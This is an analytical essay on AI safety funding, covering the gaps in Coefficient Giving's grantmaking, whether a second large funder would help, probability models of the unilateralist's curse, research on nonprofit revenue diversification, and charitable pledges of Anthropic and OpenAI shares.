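Some watchdogs may also want a funder other than Coefficient. Muehlhauser has noted that certain groups may prefer funders without Coefficient's or Good Ventures' connections to AI companies, such as the $30 million gift to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. A larger Coefficient budget would not help in such cases. An unaffiliated donor could close the gap with an endowment, or many smaller donors could give regularly. METR's costs may rise in the meantime. Todd reported in 2024 that its spending on computing was growing very fast.

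### Groups waiting for Coefficient's staff

In May 2026, Muehlhauser asked more people to apply for grantmaking jobs at Coefficient. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

Scott Alexander questioned this, naming five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million to do some good, even by Coefficient's own standards: the AI research and testing groups Palisade, Apollo and METR, the training programme MATS, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He offered the list as a quick illustration, not a considered recommendation. The total would have been $50 million, about 5 per cent of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI in 2026.

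Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he has sometimes been a recommender. Its recommenders direct millions of dollars after only a month or two of investigation. He argued that if this was easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it was hard, the fund might be doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five organisations but gave four reasons why a good group might still need money. The table shows how each would affect another donor's gift.

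| Why Coefficient has left a gap | Probable effect of an outside gift |
|---|---|
| The group wants a wider range of funders | Pays for more work and may let Coefficient give more |
| Further spending would do some good, but less than Coefficient requires | Does less good than a marginal Coefficient grant, unless Coefficient has misjudged the group |
| The group's needs have grown since Coefficient last funded it | Lets work start sooner, but may reduce the next grant |
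| The group is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion | Lets work start sooner, but may reduce the renewal |

He added that Alexander might not have heard about a large grant Coefficient had recently approved. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the previous year.

Muehlhauser's reasons count against part of Alexander's argument. The fund's grants could do some good and still fall short of Coefficient's standard, so the fund could be worth having even if Coefficient declined to copy it. Many of the fund's grantees had also received money from Coefficient. But Muehlhauser said private information made him doubt some of the others, and he wondered whether recommenders with more time would have chosen them.

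His second reason is harder to reconcile with unspent money. If waiting a year reduces the good a grant does by a fifth, Coefficient would do better to give the money now to any group that would do more than 80 per cent as much good with it as Coefficient normally requires. Giving more to a group it already knows should take less staff time than making a new grant. Alexander's suggestion therefore makes sense for groups just below the usual standard, but not for those far below it.

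Muehlhauser said that much of the additional staff time would go into identifying work that nobody was doing, designing an organisation to do it and recruiting a founder. This takes far longer than answering an application, so a shortage of grantmakers can persist even when existing groups have enough money. Outside donors can help those groups while they wait for Coefficient, but their money can't easily replace the weeks of work needed to recruit a founder.

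This kind of gap can close quickly. Coefficient made its large commitments in August 2026, just three months after the exchange, and the multi-year grants among them will leave its staff fewer renewals to consider. A donor who gave to a waiting group in May may have paid for three months of useful work, or may only have reduced the amount the group asked for in August.

### Small, new and unusual projects

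Coefficient has good reason to neglect small grants when its staff are short of time. A grantmaker who directs $30 million in a year of 1,800 working hours directs nearly $17,000 an hour. A $50,000 grant that takes 20 hours to investigate works out to only $2,500 an hour, so it would have to do almost seven times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of the grantmaker's time. The hours are illustrative, but the difference would still be large if the small grant took only 10.

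Todd thinks Coefficient can easily miss new organisations that need less than $250,000, as well as individuals and projects that need money fast. He suggests that smaller donors act like early investors in start-ups, by funding trials and passing successful projects on to Coefficient. Someone who has worked with a researcher for three years can judge a $30,000 proposal from her in an hour, while a grantmaker would have to start from scratch.

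The early donor's contribution depends on what would have happened without the gift. If Coefficient would have found the project six months later, a $30,000 gift gains the project six months. If the project would have died, the gift may have made a much larger organisation possible. The donor can't claim credit for all of the organisation's later work, because Coefficient's money was also necessary and could have gone elsewhere. Most trials will probably fail, and a donor who can afford only one has to accept that it will most likely achieve nothing.

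Unusual projects can also go from too new to too controversial for a large funder. Someone from Manifund writes in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that Manifund had never received money from Coefficient, and neither had the related prediction market Manifold or its conference, Manifest. The writer guessed that Coefficient at first found them too hard to understand and, once they were established, may have seen them as a risk to its reputation, partly because of the speakers at Manifest. Even as a guess, this shows why an early donor can't assume that a larger funder will eventually take over.

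In 2026, Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals so its staff could work on creating new organisations. It has since sought founders more publicly. *Project Tailwind*, which appeared by September, invites people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. This could reduce the shortage of large new organisations, but it will probably do little for a researcher who needs $20,000 to finish a paper, or for someone whose idea Coefficient considers strange.

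### Coefficient's "two to five times" estimate

Coefficient published its estimate on 2 October 2025, in an article inviting people who could give at least $250,000 a year to AI safety to seek its advice. It was already advising more than 20 individual donors. The estimate is Coefficient's belief about what it can typically recommend, and the article doesn't include a calculation, a list of recommendations or results from earlier ones. Readers also can't tell whether the better opportunities could use $5 million or $500 million.

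Only two of the four reasons Coefficient Giving offers could explain why an outside dollar would be worth more than Good Ventures' next one. Good Ventures declines some good projects, and some groups benefit from a wider range of funders.

Coefficient's third reason is that other funders can correct its mistakes. It admits that it was slow to expand technical safety funding as AI models improved, and it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making grants in that area. This is a good reason to have independent funders, but it can't explain why Coefficient's own recommendations are better than Good Ventures' marginal grants, because Coefficient can't recommend a project it has overlooked.

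The last reason is that the whole field has too little money. Coefficient estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. But even if AI safety deserves far more, the shortage raises the value of Good Ventures' marginal grants as well as everyone else's, so it doesn't show that an outside donor can do better than Good Ventures.

As a partial check, Todd estimated that groups without access to Good Ventures' money had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective to win funding in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. His range overlaps with the lower half of Coefficient's. But it is a personal judgement, and the standard for these groups has probably fallen since then, because the fund's main round grew to $63 million in 2026. Coefficient's estimate may also have been slightly out of date when it was published, because Berger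 had announced Good Ventures' wider interests only a day earlier.

Coefficient also has an interest in the answer, because it is building an advisory service and would like donors to think its advice is valuable. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes support for other funders as a major new direction, adopted as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted. But the estimate is also mildly embarrassing for Coefficient, because it means the field's largest funder leaves better opportunities to others. On balance, two times seems believable for a donor who follows good advice, but five times would need evidence that Coefficient has not published.

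A donor who gives without advice can't assume even the lower figure. Coefficient's advisers may know that a group's budget is about to run out, that Good Ventures has already refused to help, or that another donor is about to pay. Someone who reads a fundraising page usually knows none of this. The ratio also shrinks if Good Ventures cuts its own grant in response to the gift.

### When informed funders have said no

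Some of the projects that Coefficient leaves unfunded are simply bad. A donor who looks only for groups without Coefficient money will find those along with the ones it missed. Let q be the share of unfunded projects that are real opportunities, m the value of a dollar to one of them, and r its value to a project that funders were right to reject. If a dollar at Good Ventures' margin is worth 1, a donor choosing at random does better than Good Ventures only if

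q > (1 − r)/(m − r)

The table gives the share of good projects the donor would need at each end of Coefficient's range.

| Value of a dollar to a rightly rejected project (r) | Share needed if m = 2 | Share needed if m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% |
| 0 (no effect) | 50% | 20% |
| −1 (harmful) | 67% | 33% |

A donor can choose badly most of the time and still come out ahead if the weaker rejected projects do no harm and the good ones are excellent. But if some rejected projects do harm, for example by turning politicians against AI safety, two-thirds of the donor's choices may have to be good. Nobody knows what share would be good, but a donor can improve the odds by finding out why a particular project has no money.

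The easiest way for a donor to learn why Coefficient hasn't funded a group is to ask the group whether it applied, when it heard back, and what reason it was given. A group that never applied may have been overlooked, and one that has waited five months may be waiting because of a staffing problem at Coefficient. If the group says it lost funding because Good Ventures left its area, the donor can look for an exit grant in Coefficient's public records, as Lightcone's supporters could have done.

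Applicants may not know the real reason, and they have an incentive to give a flattering one. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient declines the vast majority of opportunities, often because it is the wrong funder or has other priorities that quarter, and that most of the guesses he has heard about its reasons are wrong. A rejection alone is therefore only weak evidence against a project. The evidence is much stronger if a grantmaker investigated for several weeks and then decided that the plan would not work.

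A donor making a large gift can ask the group for permission to speak to the grantmaker, or to someone at another fund who examined the application. For smaller gifts, public lists can help. After its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named the organisations that would have received more if it had distributed another $5 million or $10 million. Todd warns that recommenders thought less carefully about those amounts, but they did compare the groups. One commenter on Muehlhauser's exchange with Alexander suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. Recommenders would then not have to guess whether they were filling a gap or backing a group that Coefficient had rejected.

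A donor can still reasonably fund a project that an informed grantmaker has rejected. Todd notes that Coefficient considers most agent foundations research (the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act) below its standard, and that Coefficient could be wrong. A mathematician who can check the proofs may have good grounds to disagree with Coefficient. A donor who can't follow the research would need some other reason to trust the applicant over the grantmaker, such as the opinion of an expert who has read the work and doesn't stand to gain from the grant.

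## What concentration costs and what it buys

A second large funder with its own money, staff and opinions would probably do more for AI safety than the same money added to Coefficient Giving, because it would fund many good projects that Coefficient wrongly rejects. It would also give harmful projects another chance to find a backer. Both effects shrink if the two funders think alike, and the benefit depends on the new funder bringing grantmakers the field doesn't already have. A simple model supports these conclusions, but nobody knows how often AI safety funders reject good projects or fund harmful ones. Research on other charities' income helps only a little.

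### The case for two Coefficients

In July 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, asked his readers to choose between a 2027 in which Coefficient Giving is twice as big and one with two Coefficients of the present size. The total amount of money is the same, so only the number of decision-makers differs, and Lewars prefers two. He wants new donors, many of them enriched by AI companies, to give at least part of their money to other funders so that some of these grow to a similar size. He does not want Coefficient to shrink.

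Lewars compares Coefficient to a monopsonist, the only buyer in a market. Economists usually worry that such a buyer will pay too little, but Coefficient gains nothing by underpaying its grantees, so the comparison applies more to its control over their work than over their pay. Lewars considers funding too concentrated if no other funder could take over as a grantee's main supporter when the current one left. By that test, funding is probably too concentrated for Resolution and Redwood Research, but it might not be for a policy group with a $500,000 budget.

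Lewars has a stake in the answer. He founded Ultra Philanthropy, which advises donors giving up to nine figures a year, and he manages a global health fund that pays out about $3 million a year and that he wants to grow to between $50 million and $100 million. Donors who spread their money among more funders would need more advice, and some might support funds like his. He discloses this and asks readers to discount his arguments accordingly, though most of them can be checked independently.

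One argument against concentrated funding is that a single programme officer's mistake can close an organisation. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. A second funder would reduce this dependence but make smaller losses more common. Suppose each funder has an 80 per cent chance of renewing its grant. A group with one funder has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. If two funders each pay half and decide independently, that chance falls to 4 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 36 per cent. The expected loss is a fifth of the budget either way. A second funder therefore makes a group much safer if it could survive on half its budget, but is less useful otherwise.

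Coefficient can reduce the same risk with longer grants. Epoch AI's three-year grant protects it from a bad renewal decision until the money runs out, though its managers may still wonder what Coefficient will want in the fourth year.

Lewars also thinks that people in separate organisations are less likely to share blind spots than the same people in one office. The best evidence for this is that Coefficient Giving was slow to expand its technical safety funding and admits it was still "playing catch-up" in 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting such research, but it raised only $30 million over three years, while Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 alone. The smaller fund could sustain some projects but could not make up for the delay, which is a reason to want a second funder of comparable size, as Lewars does.

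Coefficient could get part of this benefit by giving several grantmakers separate budgets, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its recommenders. This would cost less than a new organisation and would help projects that Coefficient's staff disagree about, but not projects that Good Ventures refuses to fund.

A scandal at Coefficient, or a fall in its donors' wealth, would affect most large AI safety organisations at once. Lewars points to the damage from FTX's collapse, even though FTX supplied a relatively small part of the money at the time. A second funder protects against this only if its wealth and reputation are separate from the first one's. If Moskovitz and Tuna split their giving between two grantmakers, that would protect grantees somewhat from bad judgement but not from a fall in the couple's fortune. Several likely new funders also depend on the value of AI shares.

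Lewars doubts that any organisation can assess a $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant equally well, because they need different amounts of investigation and different deadlines. That is a good argument for small, fast funds, but not for a second funder like Coefficient, which would have the same trouble with small grants. Elsewhere he suggests a system better suited to the problem, in which small funders find new projects, medium-sized funders pay for their growth, and the largest funders support the best projects at scale. Coefficient could help build that system by giving money to smaller funds to regrant.

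His last argument is that Coefficient influences what people attempt, because founders and smaller funders tend to follow its view of which problems matter. That influence can be useful, since IAPS might not have started its fellowship without a suggestion from Coefficient's staff. But a founder who wants to build a $20 million organisation around an idea that Coefficient dislikes has almost no other funder to approach, and so may never write the proposal.

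### Who pays for the discussion

Coefficient also pays for some of the writing on this question. It funds 80,000 Hours and is the main funder of Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. Both have a financial reason to soften their criticism of Coefficient, as do grantees who write about funding on the forums.

This doesn't make their conclusions wrong, and it probably has little effect on the general claim that funding is too concentrated. Coefficient makes that claim itself and invites other funders to correct its mistakes, so a writer risks nothing by agreeing. A grantee who wrote that a particular Coefficient programme had wasted $50 million would risk more. There is therefore likely to be too little criticism of individual grants and programmes, which is the kind that would show how often Coefficient is wrong.

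### What a single large funder does well

Coefficient has made AI safety grants for about ten years, and its staff know things about organisations that aren't public. Lewars concedes that it can spend money more expertly than a new foundation could, and that newcomers' grants would probably be worse at first. He regards this as a short-term drawback, but for someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within three years, the short term may be most of the time that matters.

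New funders also need grantmakers, who are scarce. If they hired Coefficient's staff, the field would have more organisations but no more people to read proposals. Suppose the field has enough staff to examine 200 proposals a year. For simplicity, every proposal is good, but a grantmaker rejects 40 per cent of them. The table shows how many proposals would win funding.

| Arrangement | Proposals examined | Proposals funded |
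|---|---|---|
| One funder with all the staff | 200 | 120 |
| Two funders with half the staff each, examining different proposals | 200 | 120 |
| Two funders with half the staff each, examining the same proposals | 100 | 84 |

In the last row, each proposal that is read gets two chances and 84 per cent succeed, but another 100 go unread. The two funders waste time whenever they both examine a proposal that either would have funded alone. Dividing the existing staff can't increase the number of good projects funded in this example, however the funders arrange their work, so a second funder helps only if it brings in new reviewers.

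Lewars suggests recruiting from outside the effective altruism movement and mentions the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Many of them could judge whether a charity's budget and management are sound, but far fewer could judge a plan for detecting deception in AI models. They are therefore a more promising source of staff for global health than for technical AI safety.

Overhead is a weaker argument for concentration than the shortage of people. A second organisation would need its own managers, lawyers and accounting systems. If these cost $20 million a year, an illustrative figure, they would take up 2 per cent of a $1 billion budget. Slightly better grant choices would make up for that.

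Two funders can also give to the same organisation without meaning to fund it twice, and Lewars says this sometimes happens with large grants. But funders can require applicants to list their other grants and applications, and Lightcone Commons avoids the problem by splitting the cost of grants that several donors want to make. Preventing duplicates takes some staff time, but that is a much smaller drawback than having no second funder.

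Doubling one organisation may not be easy either. Lewars's rule of thumb is that a large grantmaker can at most double its giving each year. GiveWell and Coefficient together gave about $1.4 billion across all causes in 2025, so under that rule, anything donors offered them above about $2.8 billion the following year would go unspent that year. Coefficient's AI grants are set to more than double in 2026, which suggests that a single programme can grow faster, though several of those grants cover more than one year. New funders would face similar limits on growth. By Lewars's account, the Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its present level of giving.

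In 2006, the investor Warren Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting a comparable one, the opposite of what Lewars recommends. This gave an experienced grantmaker much more money with little added overhead, but Buffett later excluded the foundation from his estate and, in mid-2026, from his regular gifts. Lewars calls this a cautionary tale. It is better evidence that a merged fund can lose a donor than that merging was a mistake, since the foundation spent Buffett's money for about twenty years.

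### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious argument for concentration is that some projects do harm. Suppose a group asks five funders to pay for a detailed public report on how AI could help someone design a pathogen. Four think the report would help terrorists more than governments trying to prepare. The fifth disagrees and pays for it. The most optimistic funder has then made the decision for everyone, and is also the one most likely to be mistaken.

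*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and described its mathematics. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits on his land in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, a project has a true value V*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each person able to start it sees that value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the result looks positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one person mistakenly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V*). With N people, the chance that at least one does so is

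1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1. One person would go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 93 per cent with fifteen. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards optimism. The problem arises only because the highest estimate determines whether the project goes ahead.

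Lewars takes this objection seriously but replies that it counts against hundreds of funders, whereas AI wealth will produce fewer than fifteen of Coefficient's size. Fifteen would still be too many if they acted like the people in the model. But funders who know about the curse can raise their standards. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best standard for a case in which projects' true values are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should go ahead only if the project seems to be worth at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. A funder about to back a project alone should ask why all the others declined it.

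The funders could also vote, or share what they know before deciding. One remedy in the paper gives the decision to a single person, contrary to Lewars's claim that none does. It lets an arbitrary member of the group decide, such as the tallest, and in the model it works almost as well as the more complicated rule about standards. Bostrom and colleagues dislike it because nothing protects the group from that member's errors, and because people would be unlikely to accept it. Coefficient is far better informed than an arbitrary member, so the remedy suits it better than their example suggests, but the group would still have no protection from Coefficient's errors.

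Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, cites this concession to argue that acting without others' consent has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential, which the curse partly corrected. Neither paper counts how often such actions helped or did harm. For AI safety, a useful count would include harmful projects that one funder rejected and another financed, but funders rarely publish their rejections.

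The curse matters only for projects that harm people outside them. A useless $300,000 research project wastes $300,000 whichever funder pays, but a clumsy campaign that turns a political party against AI safety damages the work of every other policy group.

### Both mistakes in one model

The same reasoning applies to good projects, for which a single optimistic funder is a benefit. Suppose there are n independent funders, and any of them could pay for the whole project. Each wrongly rejects a good project with probability p and wrongly backs a harmful one with probability q. A good project fails only if all the funders reject it, and a harmful one goes ahead if any of them backs it:

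Chance of missing a good project = pⁿ

Chance of funding a harmful project = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.4 and q = 0.05, illustrative values for a cautious funder that wrongly rejects projects much more often than it wrongly approves them. The last column assumes that applicants propose equal numbers of good and harmful projects. It shows how many times greater the harm from a harmful project must be than the benefit from a good one before the latest funder to join does more harm than good.

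| Number of funders | Good project missed | Harmful project funded | Break-even for the latest funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | – |
| 2 | 16% | 9.8% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 14.3% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 18.5% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 22.6% | 0.4 |

Moving from one funder to three saves about 34 good projects in every hundred and lets through about nine more harmful ones in every hundred. This is an improvement unless a harmful project does more than 3.6 times as much damage as a good one does good. Most of the benefit comes from the second funder. Each new funder can rescue only good projects that all the others have missed, and few of those are left after the third. Many harmful projects that every funder has rejected remain, so the risk added by each new funder falls much more slowly than the benefit.

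Good proposals probably outnumber harmful ones, which makes more funders worthwhile. If there are nine good proposals for each harmful one, every break-even figure is nine times as large, so a fourth funder helps unless the damage from a harmful project is eight times the benefit from a good one. Someone who thinks one bad project could start a pandemic may still prefer a single careful funder for work on pathogens but several for training courses.

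The value of a second funder also depends on how often the first is wrong. If Coefficient wrongly rejected only 10 per cent of good projects, a second funder like it would save 9 in every 100 good projects instead of 24, and its break-even figure would fall from 5.1 to 1.9. Muehlhauser thinks Coefficient has good reasons for most of its rejections, while Alexander lists groups that could use more money. Their disagreement is partly about how often Coefficient rejects good projects.

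The table assumes that each funder has enough money and staff for every project, but only Coefficient could support a large organisation alone. If Coefficient disappeared and a lab needed money from three medium-sized funders, any of them could stop it by refusing. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse. With the same error rates, the three funders would fail to fund a good lab 78 per cent of the time and would almost never fund a harmful one. Several medium-sized funders are therefore a poor substitute for one large funder when a project needs $35 million a year, even if their combined budgets are big enough. This is another reason to want a second funder of Coefficient's size.

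### Shared opinions and shared warnings

Funders who know and respect one another are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose three funders reach a single common verdict a fraction c of the time, perhaps because they all trust the same adviser, and judge independently the rest of the time. The chance that they miss a good project is then

c·p + (1 − c)·p³

and the chance that they fund a harmful one is c·q + (1 − c)·[1 − (1 − q)³]. If c is one half, they miss 23 per cent of good projects and fund 9.6 per cent of harmful ones. Both figures are halfway between those for one funder and those for three. If c is 1, the three funders might as well be one.

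Shared opinions do the most damage when funders agree about what is interesting but not about what is dangerous. Three funders trained in the same circle might all reject the same 40 per cent of strange but excellent ideas, while each separately risks overlooking a hazard. Together they would miss as many good projects as a single funder and back as many harmful ones as three independent funders. Hiring people with different backgrounds would help with the first problem, and sharing warnings would help with the second.

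Suppose a funder who rejects a project tells the others why. If the project is harmful, the warning persuades its would-be backers to withdraw 80 per cent of the time. If the project is good, the objection is usually weaker and persuades them only 10 per cent of the time. Three funders would then miss 13.6 per cent of good projects and fund 2.9 per cent of harmful ones, both lower rates than a single funder's.

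| Arrangement | Good project missed | Harmful project funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 40% | 5% |
| Three independent funders | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Three that share a verdict half the time | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Three that exchange objections, as above | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| Three that follow a majority vote | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| Three that must all agree to pay | 78.4% | 0.01% |

Exchanging objections can also backfire. If funders gave way to 80 per cent of objections, good or bad, they would miss 64 per cent of good projects, far more than a single funder would. Three funders make fewer harmful grants and miss fewer good projects than one only if warnings stop more than about 65 per cent of the harmful grants they disagree on and fewer than about 47 per cent of the good ones. Funders should therefore pass on specific facts, such as a plan to publish dangerous biological data, and give little weight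 to a respected person's refusal alone.

A majority vote is safer than a single funder and slightly less likely to miss good projects, but it gives up most of the benefit of having three funders. Requiring a majority makes sense for the few projects that could do severe harm. For a fellowship or a study of AI models' reasoning, one willing funder should be enough.

### What other charities' finances show

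Researchers have studied for decades whether charities with several kinds of income are financially healthier. The idea borrows from modern portfolio theory, the branch of finance that explains how investors can reduce risk by holding assets that don't all fall together. The same mathematics applies to grants. If n equal funders' contributions vary by the same amount from year to year and have a correlation of ρ, the variation in a group's total income, compared with having one funder for the same total, is

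√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Five funders give a charity almost no protection if they all cut their grants in the same year. If the five funders' grants are uncorrelated, the charity's income varies 45 per cent as much as it would with one funder. That rises to 77 per cent if the correlation between grants is 0.5, and 96 per cent if it is 0.9.

Large studies of real charities disagree about whether diversifying income improves a charity's finances. Carroll and Stater followed almost 300,000 American non-profits from 1991 to 2003 and found that those drawing more equally on several kinds of income had steadier finances, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* studied 11,335 emergency charities between 2003 and 2020 and found that diversification made their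 finances worse, after allowing for the effect of each charity's earlier financial health.

The wider literature is just as divided. Hung (2019), in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, counted about half the studies in favour of diversification and half in favour of relying on fewer sources. According to Choi's *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, two meta-analyses published that year, by Hung and Hager and by Lu and colleagues, both found that diversification had little or no effect on financial vulnerability. The studies disagree partly because financial "health" can mean growth, steady income, large reserves or survival. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, Hager and Hung conclude that the advantages and disadvantages of diversification are about even.

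Choi used nationwide American data from 2004 to 2012 to test whether diversification still helps charities in a recession. More diversified charities had steadier income in normal years, but the advantage shrank during the Great Recession. Among arts and public-benefit charities, the more diversified ones had steadier income before the recession, no such advantage during it, and less stable income afterwards. Education, health and human service charities showed no significant benefit from diversification.

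None of this research measures what Lewars is proposing. The studies usually calculate the Herfindahl index for types of income, not for individual funders, and treat private donations as one type, alongside government grants, fees and investment income. A think tank funded entirely by donations scores 1, whether it has one donor or 500. If it replaced half of its Coefficient money with a grant from Tallinn, its score would not change. The studies are therefore more useful for deciding whether Epoch AI should sell model evaluations than whether it should look for a second foundation.

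Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Well-run charities attract new sources of income more easily, which would make diversification look more helpful than it is. But charities in trouble may try everything they can think of to raise money, which would make it look harmful.

The costs that Hager and Hung describe do apply to AI safety groups. Each source of income takes staff time, and Nonprofit Quarterly warns that boards often underestimate this. If a grant of any size takes 100 hours a year of applications and reports, a group that replaces one $1 million grant with five of $200,000 spends another 400 hours a year. That is between a fifth and a quarter of one person's job. A group with 20 staff would hardly notice, but one with two would lose more than a tenth of its working time.

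Hager and Hung also argue that diversification frees a charity from the control of a single funder, though they admit that answering to many may be no better. A group with five funders can disappoint one of them without losing all its funding, but it may also drop any plan that one of the five would dislike. It gains more freedom if the funders give for general use than if each pays for a particular project.

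Choi's findings for the recession are probably the most relevant to AI safety, because they concern a shock that hit many sources of income together. She advises all charities to keep financial reserves, however many kinds of income they have. Reserves equal to a year's spending would protect an AI safety group whether Coefficient rejected its renewal or all its funders cut back at once.

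## Donations from AI company shares

At Anthropic's IPO price in November 2026, the company, its founders and its staff had promised or set aside about $248 billion for charity and other public purposes. That is more than 130 times what the known funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026. Very little of it can reach charities before spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. One founder's pledge could pay for a second funder about the size of Coefficient Giving. But many of the new donors may rely on the same few advisers, and a fall in AI share prices would leave nearly all of them with less to give at the same time.

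### From a promised share to a grant

The table follows an employee's shares from promise to payment. The order can vary, since some people pledge shares only after they own them.

| Step | What happens | How the money can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The employee promises shares to charity | She may change her mind if the pledge isn't binding |
| Vesting | Shares the employer promised become hers over several years of work | She loses the rest if she leaves early |
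| Listing | The company's shares start trading publicly, so she can expect to find a buyer | The company may postpone the listing |
| Lock-up | She waits out a period in which holders may not sell | The price may fall while she waits |
| Transfer | She gives the shares to a donor-advised fund | She may put it off |
| Grant | She recommends a charity and the fund pays it | She may leave the money in the account |

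The most important step is the transfer of shares to a donor-advised fund, because the donor can't take them back afterwards. Until then, a charity has only a promise. Even after the transfer, the donor can wait years before recommending a grant, because the law sets no minimum annual payout for these accounts.

For example, an engineer who joined Anthropic early might pledge 10,000 shares. The company matches long-serving staff three to one, so 40,000 shares, worth $3.3 million at the offer price of $83, should eventually reach charity. If she gives away a tenth of that each year and a fifth of her grants go to AI safety, the field gets about $66,000 a year. A newer colleague who makes the same pledge gets a one-to-one match, which halves both the total donated and the yearly amount for AI safety.

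### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, raising $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. The table uses the offer price, so its staff figures, which come from an estimate by the news site TechCrunch cited in Canelakes, have been converted from $95 a share.

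| Source of the shares | Value at $83 | Who chooses the recipients | What holds the money up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable for grants |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Each employee | Lock-up of up to 180 days for most holders |
| Company match of staff pledges | $46 billion | Presumably each employee | Depends on the staff pledges |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder | Not binding; lock-up of up to 365 days |
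| Total | $248 billion | | |

This total is about 17 per cent of the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* put the combined share at roughly 20 per cent in October, so TechCrunch may have underestimated the staff pledges. Either way, each one-dollar change in the share price adds or removes about $3 billion.

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, which was 5 per cent of Anthropic at the end of June. The company's board may add another 2 per cent for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at $124.50 a share. The fund would then own 7 per cent of a company worth 50 per cent more, so its value would roughly double, to $148 billion. If the share price fell, the fund's value would fall by the same percentage.

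AI safety groups may receive little of this money. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company does its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. Anthropic wants the fund to try other things, such as large gifts to traditional non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so the fund can't relieve the shortage of money for lobbying groups. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity, and Anthropic has not yet explained how it will be governed.

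The staff pledges are more promising. About half of Anthropic's employees take part, and the company had about 5,300 employees, according to an Associated Press article on KSL. The average pledge is therefore about $7.6 million, or $25 million with the match, though a few early employees probably pledged much of the total. TechCrunch's estimate of the match is 2.3 times its estimate of the pledges, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the three-to-one rate.

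Most holders' lock-up ends by mid-May 2027, or sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results early enough. Until then, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares. The match gives them a good reason to donate what they promised. If the engineer on the higher match rate kept one of her promised shares, charity would lose that share and the three that would have matched it.

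The founders' pledges are the largest and least certain part of the total. All seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, an average of $16 billion each. But Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Some of their shares become available after about six months and the rest after at most a year. A founder who wanted to fund a large new grantmaker could therefore begin in 2027, though none is obliged to begin before 2040.

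### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge. It holds about 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, according to a news brief by AI Coachella Valley (2026). It still has to sell shares to raise cash, which would be easier after a stock market listing. Selling much of the stake quickly could push the price down.

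The OpenAI Foundation's grants have been very small relative to its wealth. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience" (preparing society for AI's risks). By June 2026, the resilience programme was preparing $130 million in grants, about 0.5% of that commitment. If half of those grants went to work that other funders would call AI safety, that would be $65 million, nearly twice what Tallinn put into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round.

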